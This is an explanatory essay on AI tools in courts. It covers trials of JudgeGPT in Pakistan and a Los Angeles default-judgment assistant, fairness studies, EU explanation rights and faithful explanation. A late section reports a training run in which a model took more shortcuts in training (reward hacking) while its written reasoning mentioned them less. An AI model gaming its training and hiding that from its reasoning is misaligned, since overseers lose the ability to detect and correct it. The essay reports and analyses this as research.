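The researchers also examined about 4,000 written judgments. They had registered a plan to use a random sample from the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains Pakistan's judges, but the judges instead submitted the texts as part of their courses and may have chosen their better work. A language model, GPT-5-mini, compared earlier and later judgments by the same judge. It rated the later one better in 59 per cent of comparisons for judges with targeted training and in 42 per cent for those without access. The difference was only marginally significant.

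Two Pakistani lawyers each reviewed 90 of these pairs. Excluding ties, they agreed with the model 70.6 per cent of the time and with each other 73 per cent of the time, so the model's preferences were about as reliable as a lawyer's. But the trained judges' later texts contained more passages that detection software classed as AI-generated, and an AI grader may favour that style. The lawyers did not see the case files, so they could not tell whether a well-written account of the evidence was accurate. The study detected no change in biased language about women or religion.

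### What judges asked JudgeGPT to do

Open legal questions, such as how long a party has to apply for a review, made up about 40 per cent of the average judge's conversations. Improving text the judge had already written accounted for 17 per cent, writing new text for 15 per cent and finding cases or statutes for 12 per cent. Judges rarely asked for summaries or translations.

The researchers also classified requests by how much of the thinking judges left to JudgeGPT. In roughly a fifth of requests, judges asked it to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning or write the ruling, with little guidance beyond the facts. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked how the case should be decided. Another asked whether a man accused of smuggling was entitled to bail. If the same share applies to all 377,721 prompts that users sent up to May 2026,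 about 75,000 were requests of this kind.

A judge who made such a request may have already decided and wanted a second opinion, so the request doesn't prove that the judge adopted the answer. The researchers classified the prompts with a language model that did not see JudgeGPT's replies, and they did not check whether judges used the replies in their judgments. They also published no figures on how often JudgeGPT invented or misread a source, although Pakistan's Supreme Court has told judges to verify the tool's references.

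Judges with targeted training asked JudgeGPT for more editing and summarising, and asked it fewer open legal questions, which the course had warned were especially likely to produce hallucinations. They were also more likely to decide first and then have JudgeGPT write up the decision. *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* adds that training lowered the proportion of inappropriate delegation. Use has since fallen, from 692 people in March 2025 to 234 of the 1,531 account holders in May 2026. Some may have moved to newer chatbots.

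### Errors in Los Angeles debt judgments

A wrong judgment can go unappealed, especially when the losing side never took part in the case. If a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit over a debt, the court can give the creditor a default judgment, which may lead to deductions from the defendant's wages. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in 6 per cent of debt collection cases. Court staff there review up to 30,000 requests for default judgments in these cases each year, and spend about four minutes on each to verify more than a dozen legal requirements.

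*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgments to debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and try to collect them. Trained law students checked each case three times, and the audit used the majority view. It found that the court should have refused judgment in 4 per cent of cases because of major defects, such as a claim filed too late or missing proof that the company owned the debt. It also found that the court should have reduced the amount in 10 per cent of cases and required the company to correct its papers first in 32 per cent.

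The 4 per cent figure represents only seven or eight cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 2 to 8 per cent. Even 2 per cent would mean hundreds of unjustified judgments a year. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had not refused any on the grounds the audit covered, although six had major defects. The student auditors sometimes disagreed with one another, but that alone seems unlikely to explain why the court refused none of the six.

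### An assistant that cites the case file

The same researchers built a "Default Assistant" to help with this review. For each requirement, it searches the file for relevant pages, extracts quotations and confirms that they appear in the original. It then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and links each quotation to its page.

The researchers tested the assistant with 66 law students, who received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers chose at random which students had the assistant. Those students were on average 5.3 percentage points more accurate, a relative gain of 6 per cent, and took 26 per cent less time per requirement. The analysis uses 204 reviews from each group, fewer than the 396 expected from 33 students reviewing 12 cases each. The table shows how often the answers were correct.

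| Requirement | Student alone | Student with assistant | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% |
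| Amount requested matches the original claim | 90% | 91% | 93% |

Much of the improvement came from students rejecting fewer valid requests when they had the assistant. This spares the court and the debt buyer needless corrections but doesn't protect debtors. The assistant did help debtors when amounts were inflated, since students caught 17 of 18 inflated amounts with it and 11 of 18 without it. On the most serious defects, which should have ended the case, students caught nine of 11 with it and eight without, a difference too small to show much.

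The time limit may also have affected the accuracy figures. When the ten minutes ran out, the website marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied, so slower students could be recorded as missing a defect they had never reached. Court staff have more experience than these students but less than half as much time.

### Judges who receive a risk recommendation

Judges who see a risk score must decide how far to trust it without being able to verify it. They cannot confirm from the file that a defendant has a 30 per cent chance of missing court, whereas a student can check a payment date by opening the cited page.

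In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges override them at high rates. An override may be wise if the judge has information that the tool lacks, or a mistake if she is tired or misled by the defendant's manner. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little evidence on whether wise or mistaken overrides are more common.

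In *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (2023), Kosuke Imai, Zhichao Jiang and colleagues analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a risk assessment tool, in randomly chosen cases. The preliminary data showed little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards, though the tool may have made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky. A later study by Eli Ben-Michael, James Greiner and colleagues, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), found that the tool's recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of cash bail decisions.

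A tool can influence a judge's decisions and still have a small average effect. The judge could accept bad advice in one case, which is automation bias, and reject good advice in another, and the two errors could cancel out in the totals. The Los Angeles experiment found both errors. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students working alone had avoided. When comparing the amount requested with the original claim, students using the assistant were less accurate than the assistant alone, so they must have overruled some correct advice.

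The form of the advice also affects how much people rely on it. Worledge and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which free-form explanations made people more likely to follow incorrect recommendations, and others in which over-reliance fell when people could check the advice against evidence. A fluent explanation may make an answer look as if someone has already checked it.

### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

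Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies and finds that they assume people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which people mostly cannot do. A government can then adopt a faulty system and reassure the public by pointing to the official who reviews its output. If something goes wrong, the official takes the blame instead of the agency or its supplier. Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt a system, that it is suitable and that the planned oversight works, and to submit that evidence for public approval.

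The Los Angeles experiment partly answers Green. Given ten minutes, a checklist and links to the evidence, people caught most of the assistant's errors. On six of the seven requirements, they were also slightly more accurate with the assistant than it was alone, although the differences were not statistically significant. Oversight can therefore work for some tasks under good conditions. That dependence on conditions is a reason to test it in each court, as Green proposes, because a court that adopted the software but kept the four-minute review would not have the same safeguard.

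His argument also applies to JudgeGPT. Pakistan's judges keep full authority over their decisions, and their training stressed verification. But the trial did not measure how often they opened the footnotes, so nobody can say whether the oversight was real.

### Checking what the software left out

Full verification, as with VICTOR in Brazil, takes about as long as doing the work without AI. Partial verification is faster, but it usually means comparing the software's statements with the pages they cite, which can expose false statements but not omissions. If the summary of the disability appeal contains 20 accurate sentences but omits the doctor's remark about standing, a tribunal member could check all 20 and find nothing wrong.

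Citations reduce this problem only for some answers. A reviewer can use one quotation to check the Default Assistant's report that a company stated the last payment date. But if the Default Assistant reports that the file contains no proof of ownership, there is nothing to quote, and the reviewer may have to look through the whole file, which averages 55 pages. A correct quotation can also mislead. The complaint might give a payment date in 2022, while a bank statement 30 pages later shows that the debtor last paid in 2018, which would put the claim outside California's four-year limit.

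JudgeGPT has a similar weakness, because it bases its answer on ten passages from a keyword search. A judge can read all ten and still miss a binding precedent that uses different words from the search. She would have to do her own research to find it, which is the work she hoped to avoid.

A court could at least measure what it misses by having staff read a random sample of files in full, without seeing the software's output, and comparing the results. Full human review may also be cheaper than it sounds. The student auditors in Los Angeles took 14 minutes to review each case carefully once. At that pace, 30,000 cases would take about 7,000 hours a year instead of the present 2,000, and the extra 5,000 hours would require roughly three more full-time staff. That is a modest expense for the largest trial court in the United States, but many smaller courts may not be able to find the staff.

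### Tasks that suit an assistant

The best-supported use is finding a specific fact, such as a date, balance or address, in a long file when the software can show the page it came from. Checking the answer then takes much less time than finding it by hand. Worledge and colleagues suggest that the software could help in the same way with eviction cases, where staff have to compare leases with rent records.

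Evidence on summaries is less encouraging. Worledge and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. AI highlighting of the original text cut their time by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Newer models may write better summaries, but readers still can't see what a summary leaves out, whereas highlighting keeps the full text on the page.

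Using AI to edit a judge's own draft also seems fairly safe, because the judge knows what the text should mean and can compare the two versions. The Pakistani trial gives this some support, since training shifted judges' use of AI towards such editing and the measured quality of their writing did not fall. No trial has yet shown that judges decide cases better when they ask a model who should win.

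The Los Angeles court and the Stanford team plan a year-long study of the Default Assistant in real debt cases. The students used it for a single session and may have been unusually alert because it was new to them. Court staff would use it on hundreds of files, and after months of mostly correct recommendations they may stop opening the cited pages.

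## How people rate the fairness of automated decisions

The trials in Pakistan and Los Angeles measured the work of judges and reviewers, not the reactions of the people whose cases they handled. Psychologists have studied such reactions since the 1970s under the name procedural justice, which means how fairly people think an authority reaches its decisions. They find that people who lose a case accept the result more readily if they could tell their side and the court treated them with respect. The American psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people obey the law partly because they think it is fair.

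People may value speaking because it could change the result. They also often rate a process as fairer when they can speak, even if their words have little influence, because a court that asks for their view treats them as members of the community. A hearing that looks like a sham doesn't have this effect, because people must believe that someone listened. Reasons for the decision help too, especially for the losing side, and specific reasons satisfy people more than vague ones. A machine can record a statement and issue reasons, so researchers wanted to know whether people value the chance to speak and the reasons when a machine provides them.

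### The same case with a different judge

Because few courts let machines decide cases, most studies use vignettes, which are short stories about a case. Researchers randomly assign each respondent to read about a human or a machine judge and keep the rest of the story the same. A difference in the average ratings should then come from the type of judge.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, gave 1,710 American adults stories about decisions made by humans or machines in September 2020. The main character, John Smith, always loses. Depending on the story, he is refused a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens, denied bail on a marijuana charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter after a bank teller has a fatal heart attack during his robbery. The stories describe both the humans and the machines as highly competent. In some versions John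 has a hearing. If a machine is deciding, he speaks to a computer that transcribes his words for the algorithm. In some versions anyone can follow the decision on a flowchart, and in others it is too complex to describe simply.

Respondents rated how strongly they agreed that the procedure was fair, on a scale from 1 to 7. Their ratings were 0.47 points lower on average for the machine. The averages for each case can be calculated from the published regression results.

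| Case | Human | Machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera refund (arbitration) | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.35 |
| Bail | 4.6 | 4.2 | 0.41 |
| Sentencing | 5.0 | 4.4 | 0.56 |

The gap between ratings of human and machine judges did not differ by a statistically significant amount across the three types of case, although one might expect people to object to a machine much more in sentencing, which calls for moral judgment, than in a dispute over a smudge. The type of case affected ratings more than whether the judge was a human or a machine. Respondents rated a machine that imposed the maximum sentence higher than a human arbitrator who refused a refund, perhaps because they distrust private arbitration.

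A second experiment, in March 2021, gave 5,086 people only the bail case and found a gap of 0.58 points. Because this is roughly a third of a standard deviation, many people who read about the machine still gave higher ratings than many who read about the human.

### Hearings and reasons

In the larger experiment, a hearing raised the fairness rating by 0.29 points and an understandable decision raised it by 0.30. Together these almost equal the gap between human and machine judges, and a machine that offered both was rated about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this algorithmic offsetting. But hearings and understandable decisions raised the ratings of human judges at least as much, so the gap remains if a human court offers them too. Offsetting is therefore most plausible where the existing human procedure is poor, for example where an official rejects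 claims on paper without explanation.

The respondents also rated the judge's accuracy and thoroughness, whether the judge understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had a voice. In a statistical analysis, beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the gap and thoroughness for 27 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for understanding and 2 per cent for voice. If that is right, people might come to accept machines that proved accurate. However, respondents rated fairness first, and those who disliked the idea of a machine judge may then have given it lower ratings on everything else. The researchers also acknowledge that their analysis rests on assumptions nobody can verify.

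German evidence on giving reasons is more encouraging for automation. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people official letters about an asylum seeker's request to move closer to his sister, a daycare place and admission to a master's course. Each letter either carried an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated. When the letters gave no reasons, people rated the automated ones almost 0.6 points lower for fairness on a 7-point scale than the signed ones. The gap fell to about 0.2 when the letters gave a reason specific to the applicant, such as a lack of free places at her chosen daycare centres.

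Unlike the flowcharts in the American study, these reasons raised the ratings of automated decisions more than those of human ones. The automated letters gained about 1.2 points and the signed letters 0.8. An automated letter with a specific reason scored about 0.6 points higher than a signed letter with none.

Respondents also gave ratings 0.3 to 0.4 points higher when a sentence said only that the decision followed the "applicable regulations", even though this told the applicant nothing useful. An agency could therefore look fairer by adding that sentence to every letter, without changing any decisions.

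### Ratings of judges who use AI as an aid

Recent findings differ on whether people mind a judge taking advice from AI. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments with 7,651 participants and added a third type of court, in which a human judge consults an algorithm's recommendation but makes the final decision. The fairness gap disappeared with this arrangement, even when the judge reviewed the recommendation only briefly. In a talk on the same research, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, Hermstrüwer (2026) explains that the stories described the judge's review as either thorough or brief. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, ran a smaller experiment with 264 people and also found that they viewed joint decisions much like human ones.

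Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, found that people gave lower ratings even when AI only assisted the judge. They asked 1,800 Americans, with equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and White respondents, about a judge deciding on bail or a sentence. Respondents rated fairness and legitimacy from 1 to 5. They also picked words to describe the judge, which were scored as plus one if positive and minus one if negative.

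| The judge relies on | Fairness | Legitimacy | Word score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise only | 3.44 | 3.32 | 7.2 |
| Expertise and an AI tool | 3.35 | 3.24 | 5.6 |
| An AI tool only | 3.21 | 3.14 | 1.4 |

The differences in fairness are much smaller than those in the word score, perhaps because of the questions asked. Only one of the four items in the fairness scale asked about the judge in the story. The other three asked about judges in general, and one short story is unlikely to change people's opinions of judges much.

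The penalty for AI assistance was about a fifth of a standard deviation. Demir's experiment was probably too small to detect a difference of that size, since equal groups would have had only 88 people each. But sample size can't explain the conflicting result of the much larger 2026 study. The wording of the stories may explain it, because a judge who "retains final authority" over a recommendation may sound more in control than one who mixes expertise with a tool.

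The bottom row of the table also describes a human judge, but one who relies entirely on the software. People rated that judge clearly lower, whereas in the 2026 experiments a brief review was enough to close the gap. People seem to object when they are told outright that the judge added nothing, but not when they are told that the judge had a quick look. An official with 67 seconds for each benefit decision could truthfully claim to have had a quick look. Chen and colleagues call this danger "human-washing", and it matches Ben Green's warning that a nominal reviewer can make a faulty system look safe. The effect of more human oversight may depend on the setting, since Henning and Langenbach cite earlier work in which it did raise perceived fairness.

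The studies also conflict on race. In the 2026 experiments, human review closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals, and Hermstrüwer reports that Black participants rated the mixed court as less fair than White participants did. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng in which ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did. Fine and colleagues also report more favourable ratings from Black respondents, who averaged 3.39 for fairness, compared with 3.32 among White and 3.30 among Hispanic respondents. They suggest that Black people may see AI as a check on biased judges. But those averages include ratings of a judge who used no AI, so they are poor evidence of a preference for AI. A court shouldn't assume that either software or a human reviewer will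 reassure people who already distrust it.

### Other countries and people with something at stake

Studies outside the United States and Europe often address different questions. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* describes two experiments in which about 3,500 people in Japan acted as jurors and chose sentences in murder cases. The experiments test how far jurors rely on a human judge or an AI, not whether a defendant would find the process fair. Fu and Liu (2025), in *Who Prefers AI to Humans?*, surveyed 1,042 urban residents of China on how a preference for evaluation by AI relates to people's cultural and political standing. Neither design yields a figure comparable to the half-point gap in the United States. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also warn that their results may not apply in other legal cultures.

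There is even less evidence from people who have been to court. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) lists research on court users by the National Center for State Courts, an American non-profit, and Thomson Reuters. More than 70 per cent supported AI for auxiliary functions, and only 27 per cent thought courts gave people adequate help. Support for a chatbot that explains a form is little evidence of support for a machine that rules on the claim. In the German study, people with experience of a procedure, such as applying for daycare, gave higher fairness ratings. That result combined ratings of signed and automated letters, so it doesn't show that experience makes people more comfortable with automation.

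*Judged by Robots* (Locci and Massoni, 2025) reports an experiment that punished its own participants. They played a public good game, in which players choose how much to contribute to a common pot and can be penalised for contributing too little. People who had broken the rules badly preferred an algorithm to a human punisher when they didn't know how severe the penalty would be. Participants rated human and algorithmic penalties as about equally fair, except that they rated a human who chose a milder penalty as fairer. This fits the argument that people value mercy from a human judge, although losing points in a game is far less serious than losing custody of a child.

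### From attitudes to rights

The vignettes partly support Lord Sumption's prediction that people will accept an unwelcome ruling less readily from a machine. John always loses, and respondents rate the machine as less fair. Someone who defends a right to a human judge might cite this fairness gap. But respondents did not say whether John would obey the ruling or appeal, and the research that links perceived fairness to obedience was about human authorities.

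Litigants may also react differently from people who spend a few minutes reading a story. A feature in The Nation (2026) argues that robot judges can't reproduce the feeling of having someone listen to your argument, and that any sense of fairness they create will not last in practice. The American respondents thought a hearing before a machine was worth having, but none of them had just been through one about their own bail. Their ratings could also be lower than those of real litigants. John's story doesn't mention delay, and a real defendant in jail might rate a machine more highly if the alternative were another six months of waiting.

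The preference for humans may also fade. The 2020 and 2021 surveys came before ChatGPT, and if doubts about accuracy explain much of the gap in fairness ratings, a public record of accurate automated decisions could reduce it. The gap still appears in research published in 2026, so familiarity has not removed it yet, and a scandal over wrong decisions could widen it. A right based only on these ratings would become stronger or weaker as they changed.

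Even a stable preference for a procedure would not prove that it is just. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia illustrate this problem by imagining long hearings that never affect the machine's ruling and soothing explanations that are untrue. Average ratings, like average error rates, can also hide a small group that the system treats badly.

Courts need public acceptance whether or not the public is right. Judges have few means to enforce a ruling and rely on most losing parties to comply. Flórez Rojas (2025) argues in *Algocracy in the Judiciary* that the legitimacy of law depends on both normative correctness and social acceptance that grows out of trust. Suppose a court decides 10,000 debt claims a year against debtors, and 80 per cent of them pay without enforcement. If that fell to 75 per cent if a machine decided the claims, creditors would have to send bailiffs in 500 more cases a year, and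 some of the savings from automation would be lost.

This is a good reason for a court to take the ratings seriously before it automates anything, but it only weakly supports a right to a human judge. In Germany, specific reasons raised ratings by more than a human signature did, so an argument from public attitudes would favour a right to reasons before a right to a human judge. A court could get better evidence than vignettes provide by running a pilot for small claims. It could randomly assign consenting parties to a human or a machine, with an appeal to a human judge in both cases, then ask the losing parties how fair the process was and record how many paid.

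## Whether an automated decision can be explained

German respondents thought an automated letter with specific reasons was fairer than a signed letter with none. But some of the explanations an agency can give for an automated decision leave a claimant with nothing to argue against on appeal.

Suppose the law pays a disability benefit to anyone who cannot stand for more than 20 minutes. Software compares each claim with earlier ones and scores it from 0 to 100, and the agency refuses every claim that scores below 50. A woman whose doctor wrote that she cannot stand for more than 10 minutes scores 41, so the agency refuses her claim.

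| Kind of explanation | What the agency might write to her |
|---|---|
| Notice | We used an automated system to assess your claim. |
| General description | The system compares your medical and work records with 40,000 earlier claims. We refuse claims that score below 50. |
| Factors in this case | Your score was 41. Your recent payslips lowered it more than anything else. |
| Legal reasons | The law pays people who cannot stand for more than 20 minutes. You worked in a shop in March, so we find that you can. |

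She needs the legal reasons most, because the tribunal will decide whether she meets the legal test. She can reply that the payslips record sick pay and that she did not work in March. Notice gives her nothing to dispute, but without it she might not know to ask for more. The general description is more useful to a charity that wants to challenge the cut-off of 50 on behalf of everyone.

The factors matter when they differ from the legal reasons. Perhaps her score was low mainly because she lives in a district where the agency had refused many earlier claims, and an official then found the payslips and based the letter on them. The letter would justify the refusal, but it would not be a faithful explanation, which names what actually produced the decision. She can win without knowing about the district if the tribunal hears her claim afresh, but if she wants to prove discrimination, her whole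 case may depend on it. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, quotes the American law professor Margot Kaminski, who writes that people with a right to correct errors need to see the errors, and people with a right against discrimination need to see which factors counted.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

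The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation only in Recital 71, which is part of its non-binding preamble. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, which could mean an explanation of one person's result or only a general description of the system. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) still describes the right to an explanation as implicit.

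The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) settled much of this dispute in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score, but that score showed very good credit, so it could not explain the refusal.

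The court held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of her own result. Even if the system was complex, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise form that she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that, for a credit profile like hers, it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result.

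Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets allowed it to withhold the rest. The court held that a company making this argument must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria therefore could not apply a law that generally refused access whenever access would reveal a trade secret. Under this rule, a judge could have examined the secret COMPAS method used to assess Eric Loomis in Wisconsin, though Loomis might still not have seen it.

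The judgment does less to help people verify an explanation. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the woman's data, the formula and the value it gave her for each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that the woman could test whether the explanation was true. The CJEU did not require this list, so she may have to rely on an authority or a court to check. Enforcement was also too slow to help someone like a benefit claimant with one month to appeal. An Austrian court ruled against the company in October 2019, more than five years before the CJEU clarified what it had to explain, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

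The right to an explanation under article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR mainly covers solely automated decisions, which since the SCHUFA case can include a score that someone else relies on heavily. If an official seriously weighs a claimant's score against her doctor's letter, the claimant may not have this right.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act partly fills this gap because it also covers decisions that a person makes based on a high-risk system's output. The text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* lets people ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. They can ask only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Recital 171, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, is narrower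 because it refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

A court's judgment should already contain the main elements of the decision. For litigants, article 86 adds information about the system's role, for example that software drafted the findings and the judge changed two sentences.

It is unclear whether article 86 applies yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026, when most of the Act began to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the 2026 amendments did not change this general starting date. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex postpones sections 1 to 3 of chapter III to December 2027 for systems like those in courts. This does not cover article 86, which is in chapter IX. But the right exists only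 for high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed sections. A claimant could argue that she already has the right, and an agency could reply that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027.

If the software is older, the agency could also rely on the Act's temporary exemption for existing systems. For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

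BEUC wants the reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet* to apply to article 86 too. It argues that an explanation should let people recognise a breach of the Act, such as a lack of effective human oversight, and then complain to the authorities. It also wants organisations to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons if they refuse to explain one. BEUC is a consumer lobby, but its reading follows the CJEU's view that an explanation must enable people to use their other rights.

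### Technical ways to explain a result

The simplest way to make a decision explainable is to use software with rules that people can read. A program that rejects late appeals, or a scorecard with a few published weights, needs no separate explanation because people can read the exact rule it applied. Such software may be less accurate. In the New York bail study, for example, a complex model did better than a simpler regression. A readable rule can also be unfair, such as a scorecard that deducts ten points for living in a certain district, even though it lets a claimant see exactly why she lost.

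If the software is too complex to read, a second program can produce a simple rule that imitates it. Prajescu and Confalonieri describe LORE, a method that does this by comparing the system's inputs and outputs. For the disability claim, it might produce the rule "if the claimant has recent payslips and is under 50, refuse", along with the changes that would reverse the result. LORE needs no access to the system's inner workings, so an auditor could use it even when the code is secret. But the rule only approximates the system's behaviour around one case, and it may be wrong for another claimant whose file is slightly different.

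Feature attribution divides a score among the facts that went into it. This is straightforward if the software adds up points, but harder if facts have an effect only in combination. Suppose a claim like hers would score 61 if it included no recent payslips and the claimant was over 50. Changing either fact alone would leave the score at 61, but changing both would reduce it to 41.

One method removes or changes each fact in the full file in turn. Removing the payslips raises the score by 20 points, and so does changing the age, so the two effects add up to 40 points even though the score dropped by only 20. Another method, which calculates Shapley values, adds the facts in every possible order and averages their effects. The payslips don't lower the score if they are added first and lower it by 20 points if they are added second, so their average effect is 10 points, as is that of age. Both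 methods describe the software correctly, but an agency could tell the claimant that her payslips lowered her score by 20 points or by 10. She could not learn from either number which legal condition she failed to meet.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the result, such as "had your income been below €300 a month, we would have accepted your claim." It is short, does not reveal the formula, and resembles what the CJEU suggested. But many counterfactuals can be true at once. The claimant might also have succeeded if she had lived in the next district. If the agency mentions only her income, its explanation is true but leaves out the factor she would most want to challenge.

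The claimant could avoid this problem by choosing the question herself. Prajescu and Confalonieri also describe semi-factual explanations, which identify facts that made no difference. If she asks about the district, the agency can rerun her claim with another address and tell her whether it would still be refused. But if the software responds to a clinic's name that is common only in her district, changing the address alone will not reveal it.

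Argument-based methods come closest to how lawyers reason. A system can represent a precedent as one rule in favour of the claimant, another in favour of the agency, and a third that determines which prevails. In the disability case, the claimant's inability to stand supports payment, and her recent work supports refusal. The recent work prevails unless her payslips record sick pay, so she can see where her evidence would change the result.

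Prajescu and Confalonieri consider this the most robust basis for explaining legal AI, because legal rules have exceptions and people can contest them. They acknowledge that turning cases into formal rules is complex and that nobody has yet properly tested these methods in judicial settings. The explanation is faithful if the arguments themselves decide the claim. But if a statistical score decides it and a second program finds arguments to match, the explanation may look just as persuasive without being faithful.

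A language model can write legal reasons without anyone first turning the law into formal rules. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) lists what such reasons must get right, including which version of a law was in force at the relevant time and who has the burden of proof. Suppose the evidence on whether a claimant can stand is evenly balanced. A draft that refuses payment because "the evidence does not show that she cannot stand" places the burden of proof on her. If the law places that burden on an agency that stops an existing payment, the draft is wrong, and her lawyer can see the error in the text.

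Linna and Linna concluded that existing techniques solved some narrow problems but fell short where a judge needs discretion and transparent, justifiable reasoning. They did not test any systems, and models have improved since. But even if a newer model gives better legal reasons for a result, that does not show that those reasons led to the result.

### Whether a model's written reasoning is faithful

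Many recent models write out intermediate steps on the way to an answer. Google has published evidence that these steps can leave out something important, so they may not provide the faithful explanation that a polished ruling lacks.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn a high score in training without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the figures. During training, wording related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model's reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per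 cent by the end.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the unmentioned ones increased from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run without the penalty, the wording stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

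The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released. Even at the end, the reasoning mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts, so reading it would still have exposed most of them. But the result suggests that training a court's software to write acceptable reasons may not correct how it decides. If a developer penalised a model for mentioning a claimant's nationality, the model might stop mentioning nationality but still base its decisions on it. A reviewer who searched the reasoning for the word would then conclude that the developer had solved the problem.

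Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scores higher than all current models on a test of how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not exist yet. This ability makes reasoning that shows no problems less reassuring, though it is not evidence that a model hides anything.

The parties to a case would normally see even less. They would receive the ruling, with the reasons written for them, but not the working text the model produced beforehand.

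### Human judges may leave things out too

The best reply is that human judges' reasons can also fail to reflect why they decided as they did. The judges in the war crimes experiment never mentioned the sympathy that seems to have influenced them, and some may not have been aware of it. Courts would have to exclude human judges too if they excluded every decision-maker whose reasons might omit a real cause.

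This is a good argument against holding machines to a standard that no judge meets. It does not show that machines and judges are equally trustworthy, because lawyers know from long experience what can sway a judge. A judge must normally step aside if she is related to a party or has money at stake in the case, whatever reasons she might give for her ruling. A model could respond to something no lawyer would think to ask about, such as whether a doctor's letter was typed or handwritten.

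The machine is easier to examine in another respect, because a tribunal can have software decide the same case again with one fact changed, as often as it likes, while a judge can't forget the first decision. Each version must be run repeatedly because a language model's answers can vary by chance. Suppose a model refuses the disability claim in 20 of 25 runs with the claimant's real address and in 8 of 25 with an address in another district. If the law makes the address irrelevant and the written reasons never mention it, those reasons are unfaithful, and the tribunal can establish this without understanding the model's internal processing.

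Such tests can reveal a factor's influence only if somebody thinks to vary that factor, and the supplier or the agency has to allow the testing. The tests could still give a claimant better evidence of a hidden influence on an automated decision than she could ever get of one on a human judge's decision.

### Faithful explanation or public justification

Courts could insist on faithful explanations or settle for adequate public justification, meaning reasons that support the result in law and that the parties and an appeal court can test. Linna and Linna describe the second standard when they write that every step in a legal decision must be justifiable and open to control. Courts mostly apply the same standard to human judges, since an appeal court examines the reasons in a judgment and not what the judge was thinking.

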